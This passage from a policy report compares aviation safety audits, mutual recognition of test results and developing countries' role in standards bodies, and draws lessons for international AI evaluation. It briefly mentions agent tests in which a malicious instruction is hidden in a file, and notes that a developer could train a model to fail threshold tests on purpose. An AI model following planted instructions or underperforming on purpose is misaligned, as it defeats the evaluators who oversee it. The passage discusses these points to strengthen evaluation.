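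### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

ICAO's main evidence for the audits compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number there would have been if the lowest annual rate from 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number fell. But this comparison assumes that without the audits flying would have stopped getting safer in 1999, even though aircraft, warning systems and training were all improving. ICAO itself gives these improvements part of the credit.

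Regional accident rates give mixed evidence on whether oversight prevents accidents. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025 and North Asia 0.16, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026). African regulators also score lowest on surveillance, as one would expect if oversight prevents accidents. However, poorer countries tend to have older aircraft, worse runways and weaker regulators, and any of these could explain the difference. North America, at 1.68, was above the world average of 1.32. Many of its accidents involved damage on the ground or a tail scraping the runway, so the comparison depends heavily on what counts as an accident. The airline association IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents worldwide in 2025, while ICAO counted 85.

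Year-to-year changes are even harder to interpret. The global accident rate rose to 2.56 per million departures in 2024, according to ICAO, then fell to 2.2 in 2025. But deaths rose from 296 to 387 in 2025 because a single crash killed 260 people. A capable regulator can also miss a fatal defect, as the US regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

A better study would follow states with similar incomes, fleets and traffic, and test whether accidents fell after scores improved. Even then, an effect would be hard to detect, because ICAO counted only four fatal accidents worldwide in 2025. A state with trained inspectors who get problems fixed will plausibly have fewer crashes than one without them, but nobody has shown that raising the score by ten points reduces risk by any particular amount.

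### Help for weaker regulators

An audit can show that a state has too few inspectors, but it doesn't provide more. In 2014, ICAO began its No Country Left Behind campaign to help states put its standards into practice. *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* lists 109 ICAO projects with 137 states and 12 international organisations in 2025, training for more than 30,000 people, and 979 training fellowships. ICAO also sells or donates packages that combine guidance, software, courses and time with an expert. These figures measure activity rather than improvements in oversight, and people who complete a course may soon leave to work for an airline.

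Larger projects come under technical cooperation, in which ICAO recruits experts, buys equipment or manages a project for a government. The government usually pays, which favours states that have money but lack expertise. To help other states, ICAO depends on donors. Its voluntary safety fund took in CAD 0.9 million in 2025, spent CAD 1.7 million and had CAD 6.5 million left. The voluntary fund for its African plan received nothing and ended the year with CAD 261,000, although Africa has the widest gap between law and practice. ICAO's safety plan for 2026 to 2028 adds targets for regulators' finances and staffing and for assistance to struggling states, according to ICAO (2025), but these targets don't themselves provide money.

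Nigeria shows that a state can recover quickly from a poor audit. Its score of 70.12 percent in 2023 was a public embarrassment, and Aviation Metric's *Nigeria's NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%* called it the country's first failure in more than 15 years of audits. ICAO sets targets rather than a pass mark, but the Nigerian press treated 75 percent as one. The authorities looked for the causes and drew up corrective plans that ICAO accepted. After a validation mission in April 2026, the score was 91.45 percent, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. The next full audit will be a harder test, since Nigeria has let its performance slip before. Oman's improvement is probably more secure, because ICAO followed a validation mission there in 2023 with a full audit in 2024.

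Mexico's improvement did not last. The FAA downgraded the country to Category 2 in July 2010, offered technical help and restored Category 1 that December. It downgraded Mexico again in May 2021, and this time the country took more than two years to recover. Mexico had corrected the deficiencies on the FAA's list in four months in 2010, but that was not enough time to build an authority that would keep its staff and funding through several changes of government.

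Small states may never be able to afford a complete inspectorate. A country with six airliners still needs separate specialists in airworthiness, flight operations, licensing and airports, most of whom would have little to do. Regional safety oversight organisations address this by sharing inspectors. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority oversees aviation safety for five island states, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, and ICAO sends its validation missions to the shared authority. Sharing inspectors does not guarantee good oversight, and the FAA put these countries in Category 2 in 2020. Each government remains responsible under the Chicago Convention for the work it delegates.

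ICAO has started to assess the regional bodies too, so that a government can judge whether to trust one with its inspections. It originally planned to recognise them formally but now scores them instead. The assessments are voluntary and the regional body pays for them, which may explain the slow start. ICAO completed the first assessment under the revised programme, of the East African Community's safety agency, in October 2024.

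### The American and European lists

Critics of ICAO's audits point out that a bad score carries no penalty, since ICAO can't fine a government or ground its airlines. *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024) looks for ways to strengthen ICAO's institutions so that it could enforce its standards. The United States, however, can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes. European states have shared the results of spot checks on foreign aircraft since the 1990s, and since 2006 the EU has published a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. If the EU judges a regulator too weak, it can ban every airline that the regulator has certified. An airline that loses access to American or European airports will press its government for reform much harder than ICAO can.

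ICAO's audit results also go out of date. It carried out 15 audits in 2025, and at that pace would need about 13 years to audit all its members. When the FAA decides which countries to reassess, it treats ICAO findings as one of many inputs and considers them of limited value after two years. ICAO's new head of monitoring, Serkan Simitcioglu, has said ICAO needs to explore time limits for old results.

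The FAA cites its record as evidence that pressure works. By 2022, 90 percent of the countries it rated were in Category 1, compared with a third of those in its first assessments. That comparison somewhat overstates the programme's success, because the FAA rates only countries with a connection to the American market and drops those that have been inactive for years. An American rating puts little pressure on a state whose airlines fly only to neighbouring countries.

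The best reply to the critics is that ICAO audits states that the American and European programmes have no reason to examine, as well as the United States and Europe themselves. The American programme also depends on ICAO, because a country judged by standards it has accepted can hardly call the judgment arbitrary. Most governments regard ICAO's standards and findings as fair, and the large markets impose the penalties for failing to meet the standards.

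The division of labour still leaves the large markets with a power that other countries lack. They can change their terms alone. In 2022, for example, the FAA announced that it would freeze a country's air services to the United States at current levels as soon as the agency gave notice of a reassessment, before carrying it out. It later suspended the policy, according to the US Department of Transportation's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. And if ICAO's auditors found serious faults in the American system, few countries could realistically turn away American airlines.

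### Auditing the governments that oversee AI developers

An AI version of this audit would examine a government's ability to oversee its developers, without testing any models. Auditors could ask whether the law lets officials test a model before release, whether the responsible agency employs people skilled in elicitation, and whether it keeps testing after the developer updates the model. They would also ask for a case in which the agency found a problem and made the developer fix it. If the results resembled aviation's, states would fail this last requirement most often.

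The audit would be easier for rivals to accept than a direct inspection of each other's models, because the auditors could do much of their work with laws, staff records and test reports, with the most sensitive details removed. China and the United States already accept ICAO's auditors and lend it experts, but civil aviation authorities have few secrets that matter to national security, whereas an AI agency's test reports might describe how to make a pathogen. The audit could also show only whether the government was equipped to find out if a particular model had crossed a capability threshold, not whether the model had crossed it.

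Publishing the results would let other countries judge how far to rely on a government's assurances, but sensitive security details should be withheld. ICAO restricts its most serious security findings to a secure portal. Similarly, a report that a developer's model files were poorly protected should go to the government concerned rather than the public, because it could help thieves. An AI audit should also not reduce its findings to a single average. A government with excellent paperwork but no power to delay a dangerous release might score 90 percent, so auditors should report such a failure separately, as ICAO does with significant safety concerns.

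Evaluators are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a ministry can. Countries in a region could share a team, as the Eastern Caribbean states share inspectors, and use it to test the models that their hospitals, banks and public services want to buy. The team would need secure funding from its members, because a service that relies on donors can end up without money, as the African plan did.

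The main difference from aviation is that nearly every state has an airport or an airline to supervise, while very few host a frontier AI developer, so most questions about overseeing developers would not apply to most countries. Auditors could visit the few host states every year instead of once a decade, which would be necessary because the models change so fast. But having so few host states also removes the pressure that makes aviation audits effective. The United States and the EU can discipline a weak regulator because the airlines it oversees need access to American and European airports. In AI, the states most in need of an audit would include the United States and China, and a smaller country that refused their models might lose more than they would.

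## When one country accepts another country's test results

An ICAO audit shows whether a regulator is competent, but other countries still have to decide whether to rely on that regulator's work. Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept each other's tests or certificates without repeating them. Without such agreements, a manufacturer that sells to 100 countries could face 100 rounds of testing, and most of those governments would not have the engineers to do the tests. AI developers would face much the same problem if every government tested each new model itself.

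### Certificates and laboratories

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise foreign certificates that meet ICAO's minimum standards, so a Kenyan airliner can land in Paris without a French certificate. South Africa quotes the article in ICAO's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*.

Article 33 applies only to aircraft on a foreign register, so when a Chinese airline buys a Boeing and registers it in China, China's own regulator has to approve the design. Bilateral agreements let the regulator rely on much of the American work and concentrate on new or unusual features. The United States has such an agreement with the EU and signed one with China in 2005.

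Testing laboratories get their results accepted abroad without a treaty. The standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that it has qualified staff, calibrated instruments and sound methods, and can estimate the uncertainty of its results. A national accreditation body sends assessors to check. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accredited laboratories as equivalent to their own. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". According to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the two international groups that ran these arrangements set them up in 2000. The groups have since merged, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced that it had taken over their work on 1 January with its own recognition arrangement.

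A government can still refuse a report from an accredited laboratory. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which requires tests of electronic devices before companies can sell them, voted to stop recognising laboratories controlled by companies or foreign governments that it considers security risks. Several Chinese laboratories lost their recognition because of who owned them, although they held the required accreditation. Another government could reject results from an AI institute in Beijing or Washington on the same grounds, even if the institute met every technical requirement.

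### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators in other countries relied on American approvals for decades, until two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX badly damaged their trust. The FAA had approved the aircraft in March 2017. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check a whole airliner, so American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. By the end of the MAX's certification, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing's own employees.

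The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it to make small corrections in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. The FAA also agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

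In October 2018 a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying. That December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public did not learn of the estimate for another year. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

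The next day, China ordered its airlines to ground their 96 MAX aircraft, while the FAA assured other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy. The EU suspended MAX flights on 12 March, and the United States followed on 13 March, after most other countries that flew the aircraft. The FAA said it had been waiting for data that linked the two crashes, whereas China had considered two similar crashes of a new model in less than five months sufficient reason to ground it.

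Foreign regulators had accepted the FAA's findings, many of which came from Boeing. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including China's, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its overall effect hard to see. A foreign regulator that relied on the FAA's approval would have had even less chance of seeing that effect.

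The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. In earlier years most other regulators would probably have followed within days, but the EU and Canada waited until January 2021, after completing their own reviews and test flights. They also let pilots switch off a distracting false alarm by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not approved. China set its conditions in December 2021, and its airlines resumed MAX passenger flights only in January 2023. By then China and the United States had been in a trade dispute for years, so China may not have been acting on safety grounds alone. Even so, it had been right to ground the aircraft before the FAA did.

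AI evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. If a government institute reports that a model is below a capability threshold, other governments need to know whether the institute's staff ran the tests or reviewed the developer's results. Those governments also need a few experts of their own who can question the report, and the right to suspend recognition quickly. China, Canada and the EU could review the Boeing 737 MAX because they had kept their own experts, while many smaller countries had to choose which large regulator to follow.

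### Comparing two laboratories' results

Accreditation covers how a laboratory works, but two competent laboratories can still get different results. In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser checks for this by sending both the same material, such as portions of one batch of contaminated milk powder, and comparing their results. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* notes that organisers of such comparisons can themselves be accredited.

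Two laboratories rarely report exactly the same number, so the organiser has to decide how large a difference matters. One common measure is the normalised error:

Normalised error = (result 1 − result 2) ÷ √(uncertainty 1² + uncertainty 2²)

Each uncertainty is a margin around the laboratory's result, and the laboratory is about 95 percent confident that the true value lies within it. If the normalised error is above 1 or below −1, the results disagree by more than the stated margins can explain.

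Suppose two institutes test the same AI model. One reports a score of 62 percent, plus or minus 6 points, and the other reports 48 percent, plus or minus 5.

- Difference: 62 − 48 = 14
- Combined uncertainty: √(6² + 5²) = √61 = 7.8
- Normalised error: 14 ÷ 7.8 = 1.8

The institutes disagree. If the capability threshold were 50 percent, one would report that the model had crossed it and the other would report that it was just below. The formula does not show which is right. In chemistry, an organiser can often check results against a sample prepared with a known amount of the contaminant, but nobody can prepare an AI model with a known level of ability.

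An institute can also avoid a disagreement by reporting a wider margin. If the second institute had reported 48 plus or minus 13, the normalised error would be just under 1. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires a laboratory to justify its uncertainty estimate. Most AI margins account only for chance in which questions are in the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent range for similar questions is 74 to 89 percent. That range does not account for the evaluator choosing a poor prompt or stopping the model too early.

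The formula also assumes that the two institutes' errors are independent. If both use the same questions, they share any error from the choice of questions. The formula then overstates the combined uncertainty and may miss a real disagreement.

### The evaluation network's joint tests

The evaluation network has tried this kind of comparison on AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published exercises by the network, none after July 2025.

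| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Resistance to harmful requests | Fraud and data leaks; cybersecurity |
| Languages | English, and 14 languages for general knowledge | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore; Australia and Japan for one language each | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for cybersecurity |

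The February column covers the multilingual part of that exercise.

The first exercise was the closest to a traditional interlaboratory comparison. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how three institutes tested a Meta model on the same school maths problems. Their specialists met every week, and all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Even so, the American institute measured 96.4 percent accuracy, the British 94.8 percent and the Singaporean 89.9 percent.

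The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gaps to the limit on how much the model could write and to how the software picked out its final answer. A model that reaches that limit before stating an answer gets no credit for correct reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, although the model had not changed.

The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions. Doubling them gives approximate 95 percent margins and a normalised error of 1.02, close to 1, the threshold for disagreement.

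The gap was much larger on a reading test that included questions with no answer in the text. The United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the United Kingdom at 73.3. This was partly deliberate, because the teams had agreed to write their own prompts to see how much difference that made. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. With the margins doubled again, the normalised error between the American and British results is 9.4, so elicitation mattered far more than chance variation in the questions.

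In the second exercise, nine members tested whether two models would refuse harmful requests in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

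The institutes also used a third AI model as an automated judge. Its verdicts differed from the human reviewers' most often in Japanese, in 18.9 percent of cases. Usually this was because a response began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge passed 40 of those. A government that accepted the automated result would have missed about half of these failures.

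Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. A French and an English reviewer read similar answers about how to disable copyright protection, and only the French reviewer thought the answer gave enough detail to act on. Canada's reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so under Canadian law a request for the full text was not an attempted violation. Before governments can recognise each other's results on questions like these, they have to agree on what counts as harm.

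The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language, in which an agent might receive an order to commit fraud or might come across a malicious instruction hidden in a file. One model handled about 46 percent of the tasks safely on average and the other about 23 percent. One automated judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and a second judge in 23 to 41 percent. These rates were higher than in the earlier exercise, though the models and tasks were different. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

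The cybersecurity strand came closer to a capability evaluation. An agent succeeds at a task if it finds a line of text hidden in a computer system, so reviewers have little to disagree about. The British, European and Australian institutes began with the same settings on two open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then varied the settings separately. Removing a tool or changing the prompt had no statistically clear effect on success. More randomness in the output made one of the models clearly worse.

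Faulty tasks were a bigger problem. One prompt gave the agents the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and the mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but an institute that fixed the faults could report a higher score for the same model.

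The number of attempts also matters. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but failed them on others. An institute that allowed one attempt would miss many of the tasks that an institute allowing ten would count as solved. Doubling the agents' text allowance from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (units of a few characters each) made almost no difference with these models. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that raising computing limits changes agents' measured ability, so institutes can't assume that an allowance that was more than enough in 2025 is still enough.

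These exercises were better at improving methods than at establishing whether institutes reach the same result. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Many other members translated prompts and marked the output, and neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any of the three exercises. When Singapore runs a model and eight other members mark its responses, the members learn whether they agree on the marking, but not whether another institute would have got the same responses from the same model.

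### What rivals would have to share

Suppose American and Chinese institutes reported scores of 62 and 48 percent for the same model. To explain the difference, they would need the kind of code and logs that the three institutes exchanged in 2024. The logs would show whether the model ran out of space, encountered a broken file or stopped attempting the task. Without the code and logs, each government could accuse the other of weak elicitation or of choosing a convenient score.

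The 2024 logs contained school maths, but the log of a test on growing a dangerous virus would contain the questions and the model's best answers, which could help an attacker more than the questions alone. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material from the public, along with ways to get past a model's safeguards. Trusted governments can receive more detail under controls, and developers may need a full account of the weaknesses found. The United States and China do not trust each other in this way, and each might suspect that the other's weapons scientists would read anything it shared.

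Test questions are also useless once a developer has trained a model on them, so ISED recommends holding back a large share of each test. The usual worry is that a model will score too high because it has memorised the answers. But if duties apply above a capability threshold, a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them in order to avoid those duties.

Access to the model is just as sensitive. The network's exercises relied mainly on models that any institute could download, so institutes did not have to ask foreign companies for confidential access. The American and British institutes, whose governments are allies, went further and tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, in what NIST calls "separate but complementary tests". The two institutes could combine their findings, but separate tests give less evidence of whether they would have got the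 same score. A developer would be much more reluctant to let a rival state's evaluators tune an unreleased model, even though proper elicitation may require tuning. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that confidentiality can require evaluators to work on an operator's premises even for ordinary commercial systems.

Rivals could compare their tests to some extent without exchanging dangerous questions. Each institute could write its own secret test to a common specification and run it on the same downloadable model. If the model scored 40 percent on one test and 30 percent on the other, the institutes would know that the tests or the methods of running them differed, and they could use harmless questions to find out which. They could repeat the comparison whenever a stronger downloadable model came out.

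This comparison would work less well for the most capable models, which developers often do not release for download. An institute might also work hard to elicit a model's abilities in the comparison, then make less effort with a model from its own country. The other government could detect this only by seeing the logs or running its own tests on the model.

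## How developing countries take part in writing standards

Kenya translated prompts and marked responses in the evaluation network's joint tests, but no published record shows it running a model. Poorer countries have often had a similar role in the older standards bodies, attending and voting while richer countries supply most of the evidence and write much of the text.

Countries can take part in writing a standard by attending meetings, commenting in writing on drafts, supplying data and experts, or leading the work as chair or author. Official statistics usually count attendance, because every meeting report lists who came. But a delegate can attend every session without changing the text, while a country that writes the first draft may decide most of the content before anyone else sees it.

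Four consultants, including Slorach and Kedera, studied how developing countries take part in writing standards for FAO around 2010, and visited ten of those countries. They reported in *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities* that developing countries far outnumbered rich ones at the meetings where Codex adopts standards, but had much less part in the earlier work that determines what a standard says, which the consultants call "decision shaping".

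### How Codex drafts its texts

Most Codex committees have a permanent host government, which supplies the chair. In 2007 and 2008 the committee on veterinary drug residues met in the United States, the labelling committee in Canada, and the committees on additives and pesticide residues in China. Mexico, which hosted the committee on fresh fruit and vegetables, was the only Latin American or Caribbean country with a permanent committee, according to FAO's *Report on Codex Alimentarius and Food Safety in the Region* (2010). The chair is supposed to be neutral but decides when to end a discussion and whether the committee has agreed. The host's officials also need no visas or long flights. Codex has tried to spread these advantages by letting developing countries host individual sessions, as Guatemala did for the food hygiene committee in 2008.

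Committees usually assign the first draft to one member or to a working group, which often works by correspondence. The country leading a correspondence group circulates a draft, collects comments and sends a revised version to the committee. Taking part requires staff time but no travel. Other working groups meet in person, and delegates complained in 2009 that even fewer developing countries came to these than to the formal sessions.

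Each member also names a national contact point, usually an office in a ministry, which receives the drafts and sends back the country's comments. Where this works well, a national committee of ministries, companies and consumer groups agrees on a position first. Slorach and colleagues found that the arrangement often worked badly. Several agencies might share responsibility for food without talking to one another, and experienced officials moved to other jobs. Countries that don't work in English received documents too late to consult anyone on them. Some officials believed that a committee would ignore their written comments unless somebody was there to defend them.

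Attendance in Latin America supports the consultants' warning against treating developing countries as one group. FAO counted 38 Codex meetings between July 2007 and July 2009. Brazil attended 35 of them, Mexico 24 and Cuba 19, while many of their neighbours came to only a few. Only eight of the region's 33 countries went to the residues committee in September 2007. Twenty-two attended the full Commission the following July, so many of them took part only after the committees had settled the details.

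### Who comes to the meetings

Two studies have used the lists of participants to examine particular standards. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, looked at guidelines for the simplified nutrition labels that go on the front of food packages. They counted everyone who attended the labelling committee's meetings between 2016 and 2023, then analysed the arguments in 60 documents. An average meeting had delegations from about 61 countries:

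| Income group | Average number of countries | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 | 47.9 |
| Upper-middle | 18.4 | 30.4 |
| Lower-middle | 10.2 | 16.8 |
| Low | 3.0 | 4.9 |

In 2016 the meeting included three low-income countries, out of 31 in the world.

Yet developing countries led much of this work. Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay submitted an early discussion paper, and Costa Rica then chaired the working group with New Zealand. They disagreed about the labels, though. Chile already required warnings on foods high in sugar, salt or fat, and Peru and South Africa were among the countries that took a public-health position. Costa Rica and Paraguay wanted labels to show a food's good points too. A count by income group would not show Costa Rica's influence or its disagreement with Chile.

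The delegations also contained few health officials. Health ministries supplied 13.5 percent of delegates, other ministries 59.8 percent, the food industry 16.1 percent and civil society 0.9 percent. In 2016 a consumer group complained that nutrition specialists had no reason to come because the committee had listed the labelling proposal under "Other Business and Future Work". A small ministry that can afford one trip a year relies on the agenda when choosing a meeting.

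The other study covers the standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for older babies. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) examined 11 sessions of the Codex nutrition committee from 2009 to 2019. Of the 189 Codex members, 134 attended at least one session, but only 37 attended nine or more. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Kenya attended all 11. Of the African members that attended, nearly half came only once or twice.

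Thirty of the 37 regular delegations included people from the private sector at some point. Private-sector members made up an average of 68 percent of the delegation from Germany, which hosts the committee. Nestlé had representatives in the Kenyan, Swiss and German delegations. Of the 67 observer organisations, 40 were business associations. Kenya's perfect attendance is therefore weak evidence of whose views its delegation was presenting.

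The counts of people in both studies show who had the opportunity to argue at each stage, and poorer countries had fewer opportunities. The counts don't measure influence. Company scientists may be in a delegation because nobody in the government knows how to manufacture infant formula, and a consumer group with one good speaker can sometimes change a text.

Developing countries rely more on Codex standards than rich countries do. In a 2024 survey, low- and middle-income countries reported using Codex texts more than rich countries did (*Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve*, Food Safety News, 2025). Rich countries tended to treat the texts as a secondary reference. Boatwright and colleagues note that poorer countries often copy Codex texts into national law word for word. Rich governments can ask their own scientists to challenge a Codex limit, as the EU did with ractopamine,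 but a country without toxicologists can't easily do so.

### The Codex Trust Fund

FAO and WHO set up the Codex Trust Fund in 2003 to help poorer members take part. At first it mainly paid for travel. Fifteen members and the European Commission gave it $21 million, according to FAO (2017), which summarises an evaluation from near the end of the fund's first phase. Between 2004 and 2013 the fund paid for more than 2,350 trips to 192 Codex sessions by people from 145 countries. The trips cost about $4,600 each on average, or some $10.8 million in total, roughly half of what the donors gave. The fund also trained 1,200 people at regional workshops.

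How to divide the trust fund's money was contentious from the start. The eligibility rules were meant to balance the "sometimes conflicting wishes" of donors and recipients, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Participation of Developing Countries in Codex Standard-Setting Procedures*. The poorest countries received 60 percent of the money and up to seven years of support, lower-middle-income countries 30 percent and five years, and upper-middle-income countries 10 percent and three or four years. Donors wanted to help countries that would not otherwise attend at all. Latin American governments complained that the rules discriminated against their region, where many countries were losing their eligibility while still poor by European standards. They also said that late approval of travel sometimes doubled the airfare.

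The evaluation concluded that the fund had increased participation, and attendance held up after countries stopped receiving support. Written comments also rose, from 106 by 17 countries in 2003 to 212 by 29 countries in 2014, according to FAO. The fund probably contributed to this, but Codex standards had also become more valuable in trade disputes, which gave governments another reason to comment. The 29 countries were still a small share of Codex's more than 180 members.

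The second phase of the Codex Trust Fund began in January 2016 and was planned to last 12 years. It moved the money from travel to national Codex systems. Countries applied, alone or in groups, for projects lasting up to three years. Supporting each eligible country at least once would need $3.3 million a year, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. FAO's *Codex Trust Fund 2A* (2022) describes a project in The Gambia, with a budget of $150,000, that trained experts to prepare national positions and produced a manual for the national Codex committee.

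Bhutan is the best example of what such a project can achieve. It joined India and Nepal in the fund's first group project in 2019. At the project's closing meeting, Bhutan decided to propose a standard for large cardamom, a spice that all three countries export. It then chaired the working group, with India and Nepal as co-chairs. The committee on spices agreed on the text and sent it to the Commission for adoption. In Codex Alimentarius' *CAC48 / Coming soon*, Bhutan's food safety chief, Dechen Wangmo, says the project gave her country the knowledge and confidence to make the proposal. Codex was publicising its own fund, and large cardamom had no powerful opponents. Even so, Bhutan went from passive attendance to leading the drafting in about six years, which travel funding alone would not have achieved.

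The fund's second phase began 43 projects involving 62 countries and the fund relied entirely on donors, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*. By 2025 donors were not giving enough, and Food Safety News reported that several projects had paused and new ones could not start. Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission* reports that in November the Codex executive committee acknowledged that the fund was being phased out and asked members to consider other ways to help eligible countries. In July 2026, FAO's director-general told the Commission that FAO would still help poorer members build the capacity to implement standards, according to Codex Alimentarius' *The Codex family meets to adopt new texts, reflect, and look ahead*. This help is useful, but implementing standards takes a different skill from writing them.

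### Why experts and data come from rich countries

Travel funding doesn't produce the scientific evidence used to set a limit. Manufacturers supply data on veterinary drugs, and few of them are based in poor countries. For a contaminant such as a mould toxin, governments have to collect and analyse food samples. Slorach and colleagues found that many lacked the laboratories and inspectors to do this. Many also lacked qualified scientists with time for expert panels. An institute with two toxicologists may be unable to lend one to JECFA for weeks of unpaid reading.

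A lack of data from developing countries can distort a limit even if every expert is impartial. Sorghum is a staple in much of Africa, and mould can contaminate it with toxins. If JECFA had data only from countries where people eat little sorghum, it might underestimate how much of these toxins African families consume. Codex might also set a limit that farmers in a hot climate could not meet. The Trust Fund therefore paid for a project to measure the toxins in sorghum in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan before Codex considered limits. China's ractopamine trials had a similar purpose, but China could afford to fund them itself.

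FAO and WHO have also tried training. In July 2025 the Trust Fund supported a course in Zanzibar that taught officials from the East African Community to generate data and submit it to Codex. Viet Nam, which FAO cites as a country that has made the transition, now pays for its own delegates, supplies national data and answers all of JECFA's questionnaires. FAO's evaluators call this evidence anecdotal, and the country's rapid economic growth must have helped.

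### Joint leaders at ISO

ISO has had a committee on developing country matters, DEVCO, since 1961. It advises on training and assistance but does not write standards. Technical committees draft the standards, and a minority of national bodies hold most of their secretariats. To open up these positions, ISO encourages "twinning", in which a national body from a developed country shares a leadership role with one from a developing country. For example, the two might provide a committee's chair and vice-chair, or run its secretariat together.

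The most ambitious case was ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility that covers subjects such as labour practices, human rights and the environment. The national standards bodies of Brazil and Sweden led the working group from 2005, with a Brazilian as chair and a Swede as vice-chair. Smaller drafting groups also paired leaders from developing and developed countries. Each country could send experts from six categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a last group that included researchers and consultants. By the end, the working group had about 450 experts from 99 countries.

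ISO published the guide in November 2010, after 66 participating members voted for it and five, including the United States and India, voted against. Having a Brazilian as chair gave a developing country control over the agenda, which an assistant's role would not have done. The broad membership also made it hard to dismiss the guide as a European or American text imposed on everyone else.

But the guide contains recommendations, not requirements, and ISO says it is not suitable for certification, so a government or company could accept a passage it disliked. Agreement among 99 countries would have been much harder if the text had set a number that determined which products could be sold. ISO 26000 is therefore good evidence that joint leadership can work, but weaker evidence that it could produce agreement on an AI threshold.

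In an ordinary twinning arrangement, the developed country may keep most of the work because it has more staff. A vice-chair whose employer allows one day a month for the job will have little influence over a draft. The pairing helps if both partners have time, money and real authority, as Brazil and Sweden did.

### Reserved seats at ICAO

ICAO guarantees regional representation on its Council, which adopts its standards. The Assembly usually fills 13 of the 36 Council seats with states chosen to represent their regions, and developing countries can win other seats as well. Brazil and China have sat on the Council as states of chief importance in air transport, while Nigeria, India and Egypt have qualified through their contribution to air navigation. The Council began with 21 seats and grew as newly independent states joined ICAO.

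The 13 holders of regional seats can block a standard if they all vote no, because adoption takes 24 votes and the Council has only 23 other members. They seldom have reason to act together, because the category has included wealthy states such as Qatar and South Korea. Neighbouring countries often agree to take turns in a seat, which gives small states a chance to serve but means that a representative may leave soon after learning the work.

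Panels of technical experts draft ICAO's standards, and the 19-member Air Navigation Commission reviews them before the Council votes. States nominate the panel members and normally pay for them, so countries with large aviation industries can fill these places more easily. ICAO's reserved Council seats give poorer regions a say in whether to adopt a standard but do little to narrow the gap in who drafts it. ICAO's help with safety oversight can narrow that gap over time, because a state that employs good inspectors has people to nominate to the panels.

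### Who takes part in AI evaluation

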